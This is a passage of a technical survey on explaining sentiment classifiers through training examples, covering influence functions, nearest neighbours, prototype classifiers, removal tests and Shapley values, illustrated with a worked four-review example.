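Developers seldom train a BERT classifier with the right penalty until the gradient is zero. Yeh and colleagues suggest fitting a new final layer that meets these conditions and reproduces the original outputs as closely as possible. For an image classifier, this took less than a minute, and the outputs of the two versions had a correlation of almost 1. Garima and colleagues object that the adjusted classifier is a different model from the one the user asked about. They also point out that the method doesn't show how to trace influence through the lower layers. This second objection seems more serious for sentiment, since fine-tuning also changes how BERT represents a sentence. If a training review taught the network to represent "could have been brilliant" differently from "brilliant", the method would miss that influence.

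### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour search compares representations without using the loss or the labels. The program stores one vector for each training review, so the search takes very little compute. Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the length of the vectors, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. The dot product favours long vectors, which can put poor matches at the top. In the four-review example, D contains both "funny" and "dull", but its dot product with the test review "funny" is 1, the same as for A and B, which match the test review exactly. Cosine similarity ranks D lower, at 0.707 compared with 1 for A and B.

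Hanawa and colleagues found the same weakness in trained networks. The nearest neighbour had the predicted class in 88.0% of cases by Euclidean distance and 88.8% by cosine, but in only 57.9% by dot product. They also compared the rankings from a trained network with those from a network with random parameters. If the two rankings agree, the measure does not reflect what the model has learned. Euclidean distance and cosine passed this test with the last hidden layer but failed it on some datasets with all the layers together, presumably because the early layers stay close to the raw input.

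A neighbour's score also doesn't show whether the example supports or opposes the prediction. D is fairly close to the test review but opposes the prediction, and a user can only guess this from D's label.

### Why the lists differ

The table below shows the results for the four reviews. In the first three columns of numbers, a positive value indicates support for the positive prediction.

| Review | Fall in score when removed | Gradient dot product | Representer term | Cosine of representations |
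|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | 0.205 | 0.298 | 0.545 | 1 |
| C | 0.026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.212 | −0.347 | −0.636 | 0.707 |

The four columns measure different things, so the last three are not wrong where they differ from the first. Removal is the right measure for a developer who is thinking of deleting a review, and the gradient dot product is more useful for predicting what further training on a review would do. Representer terms show how the final layer computes its score from the representations it is given, and neighbours show which reviews the network represents in a similar way. C matters only for removal. The differences become a problem when a program shows a list under a heading such as "examples that influenced this prediction" with no label for the measure that produced it.

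With real models, the differences can be large. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*. The methods were of four kinds, based on gradients, the model's internal states, representations from separate embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets each, and scored 1,000 documents for every combination. Over the full list of documents, the rankings from different kinds of method had little in common, and those from gradients and from embedding models were practically uncorrelated.

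Schoenegger and Roth found more agreement between methods when they asked only which of two documents matters more. They could predict one method's choice from another's scores with consistently over 75% accuracy if both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, accuracy passed 65% only between word overlap and embedding models. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking, and that this may be why quite different methods have done about equally well in earlier practical tests.

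This conclusion needs some caution because the pairwise test is lenient. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each test item, and its one coefficient could be negative, so two methods that rank the documents in exactly opposite orders would count as agreeing perfectly. If two methods actually put 75% of pairs in the same order, their Kendall rank correlation would be 0.5. Yet the study reports high pairwise accuracy but negligible rank correlation between plain gradients and gradients adjusted by the Hessian. One likely explanation is that the order is reversed for some test items, in which case one method's supporting examples would be the other's opposing ones.

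The study covered text generation, and the authors say that results may differ for classification. They note that an earlier comparison on BERT classifiers found considerably higher rank correlations, though it too found only a weak relation between gradients and similarity. They advise developers who want a substitute that needs less computation to choose a method of the same kind, and this probably applies to classifiers too. A neighbour search is a poor way to shortlist candidates for an influence calculation, and it would miss a review like C.

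### Classifiers that decide by comparing cases

All the methods so far explain a classifier that predicts without looking up any examples. One can also build a classifier that calculates its output from stored cases, so that the cases in the explanation are used to make the prediction.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, replace the usual output layer with a vote. Every training review votes for its own label, with a weight that falls as its distance from the test review grows:

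weight(z) = exp(−‖h(z) − h(test)‖²)

Here h is the vector that the network produces for a review. The probability of "positive" is the total weight of the positive reviews divided by the total weight of all reviews. If h only recorded which words occur in a review, then for the test review "funny", A and B would each have a weight of 1, D a weight of 0.368 and C a weight of 0.135. The probability of "positive" would be 2/2.503, or about 80%. C counts against the positive label here, although it slightly supported that label in the earlier classifier.

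In the real system, the network learns to place reviews so that this vote gives the right label. Each pass through the training data took about 50% longer than for an ordinary network of the same size. Accuracy on IMDb reviews was 90.4%, compared with 90.5% for the ordinary network. Only one of the nine datasets, a non-text dataset, showed a clear loss of accuracy.

A complete explanation would have to list every training review with its weight, so Card and colleagues checked how well a short list would do. On IMDb, the closest review had the same label as the full vote in 95% of cases, and a vote among the closest five matched the full vote in 98%. A list long enough that the remaining reviews could not overturn its label usually had to include a substantial part of the training set. If even the closest reviews have very low weights, the input is unlike anything in the training data, and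 the user has reason to distrust the prediction.

Wrapper boxes give a similar result without a new network. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, fine-tune a language model as usual, take its representations, and pass them to one of three simple classifiers:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the k closest training examples.
- A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no rules to the representation and takes a vote among the training examples that end up in the same branch.
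- A clustering classifier finds the closest of a few clusters and gives the input the majority label of that cluster.

Su and colleagues tried these with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy changed by between −2.82% and +0.96% compared with the original models, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The largest loss came from the clustering classifier, which reduces the training set to two or three clusters. They didn't test film reviews, but a two-label sentiment task seems no harder than the tasks they tested.

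A complete explanation of a cluster's vote would show every example that took part, but a cluster may contain thousands. The developer can show only a few central examples, which makes the explanation incomplete, or let fewer examples vote, which may reduce accuracy. The nearest-neighbour version largely avoids this problem because k can be small enough to show every example that voted.

A prototype layer limits the number of cases from the start. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built one for the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, with 40 prototypes for each label. Each prototype p is a point in the space of representations, and the score of a label depends only on the closest of its prototypes:

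score(label) = the largest value of exp(−‖f(test) − p‖²) among that label's prototypes

The classifier outputs the label of the nearest prototype, and the explanation can show that prototype as a review sentence. Its accuracy was 80.64%, compared with 80.93% for the same network with an ordinary output layer. Both figures are low by later standards because the network was an older type than BERT. Hase and Bansal then used the prototypes to test whether explanations help people predict a model's output.

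Prototypes can reduce accuracy much more than this. In *ProtoSemImage* (2026), two kinds of prototype classifier reached 68.9% and 69.8% on IMDb, while ordinary networks reached about 85%. A version with the same compressed representation but an ordinary output layer reached 85.1%, which suggests that distance matching caused the drop, not the representation. Hase and Bansal may have lost so little accuracy because they started from the layers of a network already trained on the task. Developers can't assume the loss will be small without measuring it.

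A single prototype also poorly represents a review that praises one thing and criticises another. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) splits each sentence at commas and semicolons and matches the parts to prototypes separately. The two halves of "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" can then have different prototypes and labels. Because a prototype is only a vector, the system explains it by finding the closest training fragments and having a language model summarise what they have in common. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate text. It shows the training passages in which each prototype is most active, and researchers can switch a prototype off to see how the output changes.

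### Why two texts lie close together

With a classifier of this kind, the user knows which cases decided the output but still can't see why those cases were close to the input. Hase and Bansal describe a sentence that their prototype classifier labelled positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The closest prototype was a sentence praising a first-time director for handling the sappier parts of his own screenplay. They also measured how much each word of the input contributed to the match, and no word scored high enough to be shown. The match may have rested on the mixture of sentiment and praise, or on something no reader would notice. Without knowing which, a user can't tell what change to the sentence would make the classifier output "negative".

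Card and colleagues concede that it is still hard to explain why their model gives the training examples the weights it does. Nareti and colleagues likewise call their system "semi-interpretable" because people can inspect the prototypes but not the network that places texts near them.

The decisive cases are also only part of the cause of the prediction. A wrapper box explains its own vote, which often differs from the output of the language model inside it. All the training examples helped shape the representations, including those that have no vote on a given input. When Su and colleagues calculate what would happen without certain examples, they remove the votes but keep the representations that those examples helped produce. Suppose that training on forty reviews containing "brilliant" led the network to place every sentence with that word in the same region. Deleting those reviews from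 the vote would not move "This could have been a brilliant film", which would stay among whatever positive reviews remained nearby.

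## Should an explanation show positive reviews, negative reviews or both?

An explanation has room for only a few of the thousands of reviews in a training set. For a positive prediction, it could show the reviews that support the prediction most strongly. These may include negative reviews, because a review's label doesn't determine its effect. Review C in the four-review example is negative and still supports the positive prediction. AIDE, the method that Nematov and colleagues propose, therefore sorts training examples by both effect and label before it selects any.

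### Four combinations of effect and label

The four-review training set lacks one combination, a positive review that opposes a positive prediction. Suppose it also contained a review E, which consists of the word "dull" and has a positive label, perhaps because of irony or a labelling error. The equations for the best weights then become

4 · w(funny) + w(dull) = 1

w(funny) + 4 · w(dull) = −1

The solution is w(funny) = 1/3 and w(dull) = −1/3, so the score of the test review "funny" falls from 0.455 to 0.333. E affects this score through D, as C does, but in the opposite direction. E makes the weight of "dull" less negative, so fitting D's negative label requires a lower weight for "funny".

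The table shows what happens to the score of 0.333 when one of the five reviews is missing.

| Cell | Review | Question it answers | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | A (or B): "funny", positive | Why positive? | 0.091 |
| Support by contrast | C: "dull", negative | Why not negative? | 0.273 |
| Oppose | D: "funny, dull", negative | Why might it be negative? | 0.667 |
| Oppose by contrast | E: "dull", positive | Why might it not be positive? | 0.455 |

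The two "contrast" cells are harder to understand than the others. C supports the prediction because it is a negative review that the test review doesn't resemble. E has the same text as C but is labeled positive, so it opposes the prediction. E may be a mistake in the data, and without a heading, a user would probably assume it is.

The cells depend on whether each training label matches the label the classifier predicted. If the prediction is wrong and a program uses the correct label instead, supporting and opposing examples swap, and so do matching and non-matching labels. The reviews under "support" and "oppose" therefore trade places, as do those in the two contrast cells.

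### What the strongest supporting examples leave out

An explanation with room for two supporting reviews would show A and B, which are identical. Nematov and colleagues describe a similar result for a spam filter, where the four most influential training messages had nearly the same text. A user could learn from them only that similar messages had the label "spam".

Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, found the same redundancy in a plot of artificial data. The five most influential points lay close together, while another cluster had none. Their method instead looks for the set of examples with the highest value of

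total influence of the set + γ · diversity of the set

where γ controls how much diversity counts. One of their diversity measures subtracts the similarity between every pair of chosen examples, and two others favour sets that represent the training data as a whole. Comparing all possible sets would take too long, so the program builds the set by repeatedly adding the example that raises the total most.

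Even a varied list of supporting positive reviews doesn't show where the classifier's boundary between the labels is. In the five-review example, the text "funny, dull" scores exactly 0, so it lies on that boundary. A reader would get no hint of this from A and B, but would get one from D, because it combines the two words and has a negative label. C suggests that "dull" is the word responsible for the negative label.

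### How AIDE selects the examples

AIDE starts by discarding examples with weak effects. It keeps only those whose influence scores lie outside the middle half of all scores by more than three times the width of that middle half. From the remaining examples in each cell, it chooses a small set that maximises

sum over the set of (0.2 · size of influence + 0.8 · closeness) + 0.5 · diversity

Closeness is the cosine similarity between the representations of the training example and the test text. Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the chosen examples. Nematov and colleagues set the weights by experiment and found that the diversity weight made little difference as long as it was above zero.

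With these weights, the diversity term won't always remove duplicates. Suppose AIDE chooses two supporting reviews for "funny" from A, B and a third review, "funny, moving", all with equal influence. Leaving influence aside, A and B score 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for closeness and nothing for diversity. A and "funny, moving" score 0.8 × 1.707 + 0.5 × 0.293, or about 1.51, so AIDE chooses the identical pair. Longer lists make this more likely, because the closeness total grows with each example while the diversity term does not. The rule works better when several candidates are about equally close to the input but differ from one another.

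The weight on closeness also makes AIDE partly a nearest-neighbour method. C shares no words with "funny", so if the representation only recorded words, almost any other negative supporting review with a similar influence would replace it in the list. Favouring close reviews makes the list easier to read, but it can hide indirect effects like C's.

The cells that AIDE shows depend on what the user thinks of the prediction:

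- If it looks correct, AIDE shows support and support by contrast, so that the user can see both sides of the line.
- If it looks wrong, AIDE shows all four cells.
- If the right label is unclear, AIDE shows support and oppose, and the user can judge which set the input resembles more.

The case for showing all four after an error comes from an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a fish "dog". People appeared in the supporting dog photographs and the opposing fish photographs, but not in the fish photographs that supported the prediction by contrast. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the classifier associated people with dogs, and they found other misclassified fish photographs that contained people. The supporting photographs alone would have been weaker evidence for this explanation.

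The weak point is that the user has to judge the prediction before seeing the evidence. A user who wrongly accepts "positive" for "This could have been a brilliant film" would see only supporting examples. The negative review "It should have been a great thriller" might have changed the user's mind, but it wouldn't appear because it is an opposing example. Always showing at least one opposing example would reduce this risk with little downside.

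### Reviews that turn up in every explanation

Influence functions, like gradient dot products, tend to select mislabelled and unusual reviews because these have large gradients. A user who asks about ten predictions may therefore see the same odd review each time and learn little about any of the predictions.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, address this by comparing a review's influence on the test text with its influence overall. One version of their score is

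g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(z) / √(g(z) · H⁻¹ · g(z))

The expression under the root is the review's estimated influence on its own loss. A review that shifts the classifier a lot now ranks highly only if its effect on this prediction is correspondingly large.

The next table shows the formula's results for the five reviews. In the first two columns of numbers, a minus sign marks a supporting example. The last column comes from a newer method, explained below.

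| Review | Estimated change in score when removed | After RelatIF's division | Information lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | −0.178 | −0.516 | 0.155 |
| C | −0.044 | −0.129 | 0.011 |
| D | +0.200 | +0.316 | 0.112 |
| E | +0.089 | +0.129 | 0.011 |

E has twice as much influence as C by the ordinary estimate. The two reviews contain the same word, but the classifier's error on E is twice as large because it considers E's label less likely. The division cancels the size of the error, so C and E have equal scores with opposite signs. D, which has the largest estimated effect, drops below A and B.

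Nematov and colleagues object that a badly fitted review is sometimes the real reason for a prediction. One of their test messages was a joke about old ladies with tattoos, which reads neither like an ordinary text message nor like typical spam. The supporting examples included other wry sayings labelled "spam", which suggests that the labellers treated such sayings as spam. In a test with planted labelling rules, RelatIF found far fewer of the relevant messages than the ordinary influence function. AIDE keeps an unusual example if it is close to the input. This seems the better rule for a sarcastic review, since the few other sarcastic reviews in the training set may be the ones that influenced the prediction.

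DIVINE doesn't solve this problem, because it will select several outliers if they are influential and different from one another. RelatIF doesn't filter out duplicates, since A and B have equal scores both before and after the division.

### Crediting examples for reducing uncertainty

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, replace the change in the prediction with a change in uncertainty. They approximate the trained network with a statistical model that gives each output a variance as well as a value. A training example gets credit for the amount by which the uncertainty about the test output would grow without it:

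information lost = ½ · ln(variance without the example / variance with it)

This scheme applies to the small classifier if we treat its penalty on squared weights as prior uncertainty with a variance of 1 for each weight, and assume that the noise in each label also has a variance of 1. The variance of the score for "funny" is then 4/15 with all five reviews and 4/11 without A. Removing A therefore loses ½ · ln(15/11), or 0.155 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

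C and E get the same score again because this calculation doesn't use labels. A mislabelled review therefore doesn't score higher for being surprising. But the score has no sign, so it can't sort reviews into AIDE's cells. Tailor and colleagues show that RelatIF is closely related to the new method, but RelatIF keeps the sign. With the new method, a program could report that D helped determine the score of "funny", but it would need a second calculation to find out whether D raised or lowered it.

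Tailor and colleagues recommend choosing a whole list with a variant that measures how much uncertainty would disappear if the model trained only on the chosen examples. Training on A alone would remove 0.347 nats of uncertainty about "funny", and adding B would remove only 0.203 more, so a second copy contributes less than the first. Scoring a group by its removal can have the opposite effect, because A and B each make up for the other's absence. Removing both adds 0.381 nats of uncertainty, more than twice as much as removing one.

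The researchers tested the method on images and on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, but not on sentiment. With BERT, they removed the chosen examples, retrained the model, and counted how many predictions became wrong. Influence functions with EK-FAC did better when few examples were removed, and the new method was about as good when more were removed. The new method's main appeal for explanations is probably how it handles duplicates and mislabelled reviews.

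### Four lists for one sentence

In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared four methods on a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. One was their own FreeShap, a fast approximation of the Shapley value, which is an example's average contribution over all the subsets of the training data it could be added to. The test sentence was "a quiet, pure, elliptical film", which the classifier correctly labelled positive. Many of the training examples are short phrases.

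| Method | Strongest supporting example | Strongest opposing example |
|---|---|---|
| FreeShap | "a funny little film" (positive) | "a particularly slanted … fantasy" (negative) |
| Influence function | "goes down easy" (negative) | "a guiltless film" (positive) |
| TracIn | "the only young people who possibly will enjoy it" (negative) | "earnhart's film is more about the optimism …" (positive) |
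| Representer points | "a guiltless film" (positive) | "seagal" (negative) |

The top examples from FreeShap and representer points fall in the support and oppose cells, while those from the influence function and TracIn fall in the two contrast cells. For representer points, this is partly built into the method. The weight α(z) normally takes its sign from the label, so a negative review can support a positive prediction only if its representation points away from that of the test sentence.

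Wang and colleagues also list the top three supporting and top three opposing examples for each of the four methods, 24 in all. Only "a guiltless film" appears twice, and it opposes the prediction according to the influence function but supports it according to representer points. Few users would guess that the four lists explain a single prediction, though the comparison covers only one sentence, chosen as an illustration.

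Some of these phrases rank highly for many inputs. TracIn's top two on each side for this sentence are also its top two for the SST-2 test set as a whole. "A guiltless film" and "seagal" again come first in the representer lists for a very different test phrase, "unflinchingly bleak and desperate".

FreeShap's list is the easiest to accept. Its other two supporting examples are "pretty good little movie" and "a well-put-together piece", and all three opposing ones are unfavourable phrases with negative labels. Wang and colleagues count this resemblance in its favour, but a plain nearest-neighbour search might have found similar phrases.

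The cells also depend on the sign of each score, which can be unstable. Wang and colleagues placed 50 training examples in five different SST-2 training sets of 2,000 and measured each one's effect on overall test accuracy. The sign of the leave-one-out effect was inconsistent for 90% of the examples, and that of the Shapley value for 46%. With training sets of 1,000, the Shapley value did slightly worse than leave-one-out, at 50% against 38%. Accuracy is a crude measure here because one changed prediction among 872 test sentences alters it by about 0.001, which is as large as many of the effects. Signs based on the loss for a single sentence might be steadier, but a program should probably leave a review out of all four cells if its score is close to zero.

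### Typical reviews and hard ones

A review full of plain praise can have very little influence. *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) scores each training example by how much the outputs for other texts would change without it, regardless of direction. The paper applies the score to 2,000 IMDb reviews and a small network that receives the average of each review's word vectors. The least informative reviews were typical and easy, and often contained many sentiment words, while the most informative were nuanced and hard to classify.

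This result should be expected from a measure based on removal, because when one typical review is removed, similar ones remain. Which reviews are hard also depends on the classifier. This network averages word vectors and so ignores word order, which would make "not the brilliant film I expected" harder for it than for BERT.

Typical reviews can matter as a group even when each one has a low score. In a test with handwritten 4s and 9s, Harutyunyan and colleagues could discard many of the least informative images with little loss of accuracy. But once they discarded more than 80% of the images, keeping only the hardest gave worse results than keeping only the typical ones. Some of the hard images were outliers, and a classifier trained almost entirely on hard images learned the ordinary cases badly.

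A user who wants to know what the classifier generally treats as positive therefore needs typical reviews, which a list ranked by leave-one-out effect may never include. Hard reviews are more useful for seeing how the classifier handles borderline cases and for finding labelling errors, since mislabelled examples also had high scores on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that averaging an example's contribution over random subsets of the data could give typical examples more credit. The Shapley value does this, which may be why FreeShap chose "pretty good little movie", since one phrase of plain praise can make a real difference in a subset with few other reviews.

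### Real sentences and synthetic ones

The examples in an explanation don't have to come from the training set. *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars* (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020) presents XSPELLS, a method that generates new sentences near the input and uses the classifier to label them. Sentences that get the same label as the input are called exemplars, and those that get the other label are called counter-exemplars.

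The method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a vector and can turn vectors back into text. For each input, the program:

1. converts the input into a vector of 500 numbers;
2. generates 600 random vectors and keeps the 200 closest to it;
3. turns these into sentences and runs the classifier on them;
4. fits a decision tree that predicts the classifier's labels from the vectors;
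5. selects the five closest sentences that share the input's branch of the tree and its label, and the five closest that lie outside that branch and have the other label.

The explanation also lists the most frequent words in each group. One input, from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, called a director's debut "eminently forgettable", and the classifier labelled it negative. The exemplars included "This extremely unfunny movie in at 80min", and one counter-exemplar was "It is a movie fun for fans who cant stop". The contrast between the groups is clear enough, but the grammar is poor. A current language model could presumably write more natural sentences.

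The sentences may not be close to the input in a useful sense. When the autoencoder compressed and rebuilt Rotten Tomatoes sentences, the average cosine distance between the words of the original and the copy was 0.59, on a scale from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common). If a sentence's copy differs this much from the original, its neighbours may also differ from the original in many ways, and then a user can't tell which difference changed the label.

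Lampridis and colleagues report that the decision tree agreed with the classifier on 97% to 98% of the generated neighbours for this collection. This measures how well the tree imitates the classifier on synthetic text. The two classifiers were right on only 67% and 63% of real sentences. In a second test, a simple program that labelled each input by its nearest exemplar or counter-exemplar matched the classifier more often than when it used randomly chosen training texts. A harder and more relevant comparison would have used the nearest real reviews with each label. The study had no human participants.

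Training reviews and synthetic sentences support different claims about the classifier. The label on a training review records a person's judgement, and the review may have influenced the prediction. A developer can correct or delete the review and retrain the classifier. A synthetic sentence cannot have influenced training, and its label is the classifier's own output. It is evidence of how the trained classifier behaves near the input, and XSPELLS can generate it without access to the training data, parameters or gradients.

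Synthetic sentences are therefore better suited to a critic who wants to know which wording changes would alter the output. Given "This could have been a brilliant film", a good generator could produce "This is a brilliant film" and "This could have been a better film", and the classifier's labels would show whether it distinguishes between them. If it labels both positive, the developer can run an influence calculation on the second sentence to look for the training reviews behind the error.

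## Do the chosen examples really cause the prediction?

In the simplest sense, a training example caused a prediction if the classifier would have output something else without it. Researchers check this with a removal test, in which they delete the chosen examples, retrain the classifier, and measure how much its confidence in the original prediction changes. They repeat the test with the same number of random examples, because a classifier with less training data may be less confident whichever examples are missing.

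### Removing examples in bulk

Han and colleagues ran this test on a BERT classifier they had trained on 10,000 SST-2 sentences. For each of 50 test sentences, they removed a tenth of the training data and retrained the classifier. They repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Training sentences removed | Average change in confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most supporting 10% | −6.00 (±1.12) |
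| Most opposing 10% | +0.17 (±0.50) |
| 10% with influence closest to zero | −1.30 (±0.54) |
| Random 10% | −1.67 (±0.54) |

Removing the supporting sentences clearly lowered confidence more than removing random ones did, by about 4.3 points. Removing the opposing tenth of the data raised confidence by 0.17 points, which is within the error and so isn't evidence of opposition by itself. But removing a random tenth lowered confidence by 1.67 points, so the opposing sentences had an effect of about 1.8 points relative to random removal.

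These are the combined effects of 1,000 sentences. If all 1,000 supporting sentences contributed equally, each would account for about 0.004 points. The top few presumably contribute more, but this test can't measure how much more.

Researchers ran a similar test in 2021 to compare the influence function with simpler methods. They trained BERT on 6,920 SST-2 sentences. For each of 50 test sentences, they removed either the 50 or the 500 top-ranked training sentences. The figures are average changes in the predicted probability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

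| Method that chose the sentences | 50 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | −0.028 | −0.540 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 |

With 500 sentences removed, every method did far better than chance. Euclidean neighbours did slightly better than the influence function, although a neighbour search doesn't estimate effects. Similarity may be a good guide to causes when hundreds of similar sentences are removed together. Removing 500 sentences may also be too coarse a test to distinguish good methods from mediocre ones.

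With 50 training sentences removed, Euclidean neighbours did no better than random choice. The influence function did only slightly better, and the random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02. An explanation usually shows fewer than 50 sentences, so this column is more relevant to users, and it only weakly supports most of the methods.

The drops for 500 sentences are also almost nine times as large as the one Han and colleagues measured after removing twice as many. The 2021 scores used only the final layer's gradients, and the two groups trained their classifiers differently. Neither figure is necessarily typical of sentiment classifiers.

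### Comparing with an untrained network

The same researchers also used the randomised-model test, which does not require removing training examples. Like Hanawa and colleagues before them, they compared a method's rankings from a trained network with its rankings from one with random parameters. Close agreement between the two counts against the method.

The researchers compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. On SST-2, the neighbour searches scored between 0.005 and 0.056 and the gradient cosine scored −0.021, so they all passed. The influence function scored −0.296, the gradient dot product −0.290 and representer points −0.217. For these three methods, sentences that ranked high with the trained classifier tended to rank low with the random one. The researchers found this curious and counted it against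 methods that don't correct for the length of the gradients.

A partly reversed ranking is hard to interpret. The test is also easy to pass, since a list in random order would score close to zero and so pass. The test can rule out a method that ignores the classifier's training, but passing it is not evidence that the top-ranked examples had any effect on the prediction.

### When two reviews do the same job

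Removing examples one at a time can miss causes altogether. In the four-review example, the test review "funny" has a score of 0.455. Removing A or B, the two identical positive reviews, lowers it by 0.205, to 0.250, and the label stays positive. If both are missing, only C and D remain, and the equations for the best weights become

2 · w(funny) + w(dull) = −1

w(funny) + 3 · w(dull) = −2

The solution gives "funny" a weight of −0.200, so the label flips to negative. The joint effect is 0.655, while the two separate effects add up to only 0.409.

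Removing only A or only B leaves the label positive, because the remaining review has most of the effect that the two have together. Removing both changes the label, because the only review left that contains "funny" is D, which is negative. A user who tested A and B separately would wrongly conclude that the prediction didn't depend on reviews of this kind.

Adding up influence estimates gives an even worse answer. The formula gives each review an estimated effect of −0.149, so the predicted score without both is 0.157, which is still positive.

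### The smallest set that flips the label

A user who disputes a prediction may find it more useful to know which group of examples the label depends on. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. Their simpler algorithm estimates the effect of removing each example, sorts the examples by that estimate, and adds up the effects from the top of the list until the predicted probability would cross 0.5.

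This algorithm would fail on the four reviews. Removing A and B brings the estimated score down to 0.157, and also removing C brings it to 0.140. Only D is left, and removing D would raise the score, so the program would report that no set exists, although A and B form one. A second version updates the parameters as if the first set were already gone, then searches that set for a smaller one. It would fail here too, because it needs a first set to start from.

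It does better on real reviews, where a single example rarely affects the model as much as in a training set of four. Yang and colleagues tested it on movie-review sentences with logistic regression, a linear classifier, using either word counts or fixed BERT representations as input.

| Input to the classifier | Set found | Label flipped after retraining | Average size, simple version | Average size, second version |
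|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| BERT representations | 79% | 72% | 484 | 303 |

The percentages are shares of all test sentences. With word counts, almost every set that the algorithm found flipped the label. Set sizes varied widely around the averages, and for many test sentences a few tens of examples were enough to flip the label. The classifier had made some of these predictions with high confidence, so confidence is not a reliable sign that a prediction has broad support in the data.

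In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled "Manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer" negative. It would have labelled the sentence positive if a single negative training sentence, "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", had been left out of the training data. The two sentences share "sex" and "drugs" but little else of substance. Yang and colleagues suggest that someone could therefore contest the prediction by arguing that the training sentence is poor evidence about the test sentence.

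Flipping a prediction can take fewer examples if they are relabelled instead of deleted. If someone relabels A as negative, the score of "funny" falls to −1/11, or −0.091. This one relabelling has the same effect as two deletions because it removes a supporting review and adds an opposing one. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) adapted the algorithm to find examples to relabel. For movie reviews, it returned a set for about 100% of test sentences, and retraining with the new labels flipped 72% of the predictions with word counts and 73% with BERT representations. The sets often contained less than 2% of the training data. The researchers write in the abstract that relabelling this few examples "can always flip a prediction", but the retraining results don't support "always".

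Both studies used linear classifiers, for which influence estimates work best. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease searched for removal sets in the wrapper boxes described earlier. They found sets for more inputs than the 2023 removal method did, and more of the sets were correct. But their method removes only the examples' votes, and they didn't test it on film reviews.

Yang and colleagues point out that several different sets of training examples may each be enough to flip the same prediction. This is probably common in a large collection of reviews, because a classifier can learn the same thing from many groups of sentences. A review in one of these sets contributes to the prediction, but hundreds of reviews that the algorithm didn't list may also contribute.

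### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value divides the credit among the examples and takes account of their overlap. It comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. For a training review z, the calculation considers every subset of the other reviews, trains one classifier on the subset alone and another on the subset plus z, and records the difference in the score:

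Shapley value of z = average over k = 0, …, n − 1 of (average difference over all subsets of size k)

The four reviews have few enough subsets to work this out by hand. The rows below show the average change in the score of "funny" from adding a review to a training set of a given size.

| Reviews already in the training set | A (or B) joins | C joins | D joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.500 | 0 | −0.333 |
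| 1 | +0.400 | +0.044 | −0.267 |
| 2 | +0.282 | +0.033 | −0.246 |
| 3 | +0.205 | +0.026 | −0.212 |
| Shapley value (average of the rows) | +0.347 | +0.026 | −0.265 |

The row for three reviews contains the leave-one-out effects. By that measure, D matters slightly more than A. By the Shapley value, A and B each matter more than D, because each also gets credit for what it would contribute without the other. Unlike the leave-one-out effects, the four Shapley values add up to the whole score, 0.455.

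The Shapley value does not measure the effect of any particular deletion. Much of A's credit comes from hypothetical classifiers trained on one or two reviews, which nobody would use. A developer who wants to know what will happen if A is deleted still needs the figure of 0.205.

With n training examples, there are 2ⁿ subsets, so an exact calculation is impossible for real datasets. A common approximation puts the examples in a random order, adds them one at a time, records each change, and repeats this with many other orders. Even so, it requires fine-tuning a language model for every example added. FreeShap, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, avoids the fine-tuning with a kernel, a table of similarities between texts. For each text, the program computes how the pretrained model's output would change if each parameter changed slightly. The similarity of two texts is the product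 of these two lists of rates. The prediction for a test text t from a subset S is then

prediction(t) = K(t, S) · K(S, S)⁻¹ · labels(S)

where K(t, S) holds the similarities between the test text and the examples in S, and K(S, S) holds those among the examples themselves. The program computes the full table once. For each new subset, it only has to pick out the right rows and columns and solve a set of linear equations.

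The shortcut is reasonable but not exact. Wang and colleagues compared it with the slow approximation, which does fine-tune BERT, on 50 examples from training sets of 500. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.60 for SST-2 and 0.53 for Rotten Tomatoes. A competing shortcut, which fine-tunes for one pass through the data, reached 0.48 and 0.32.

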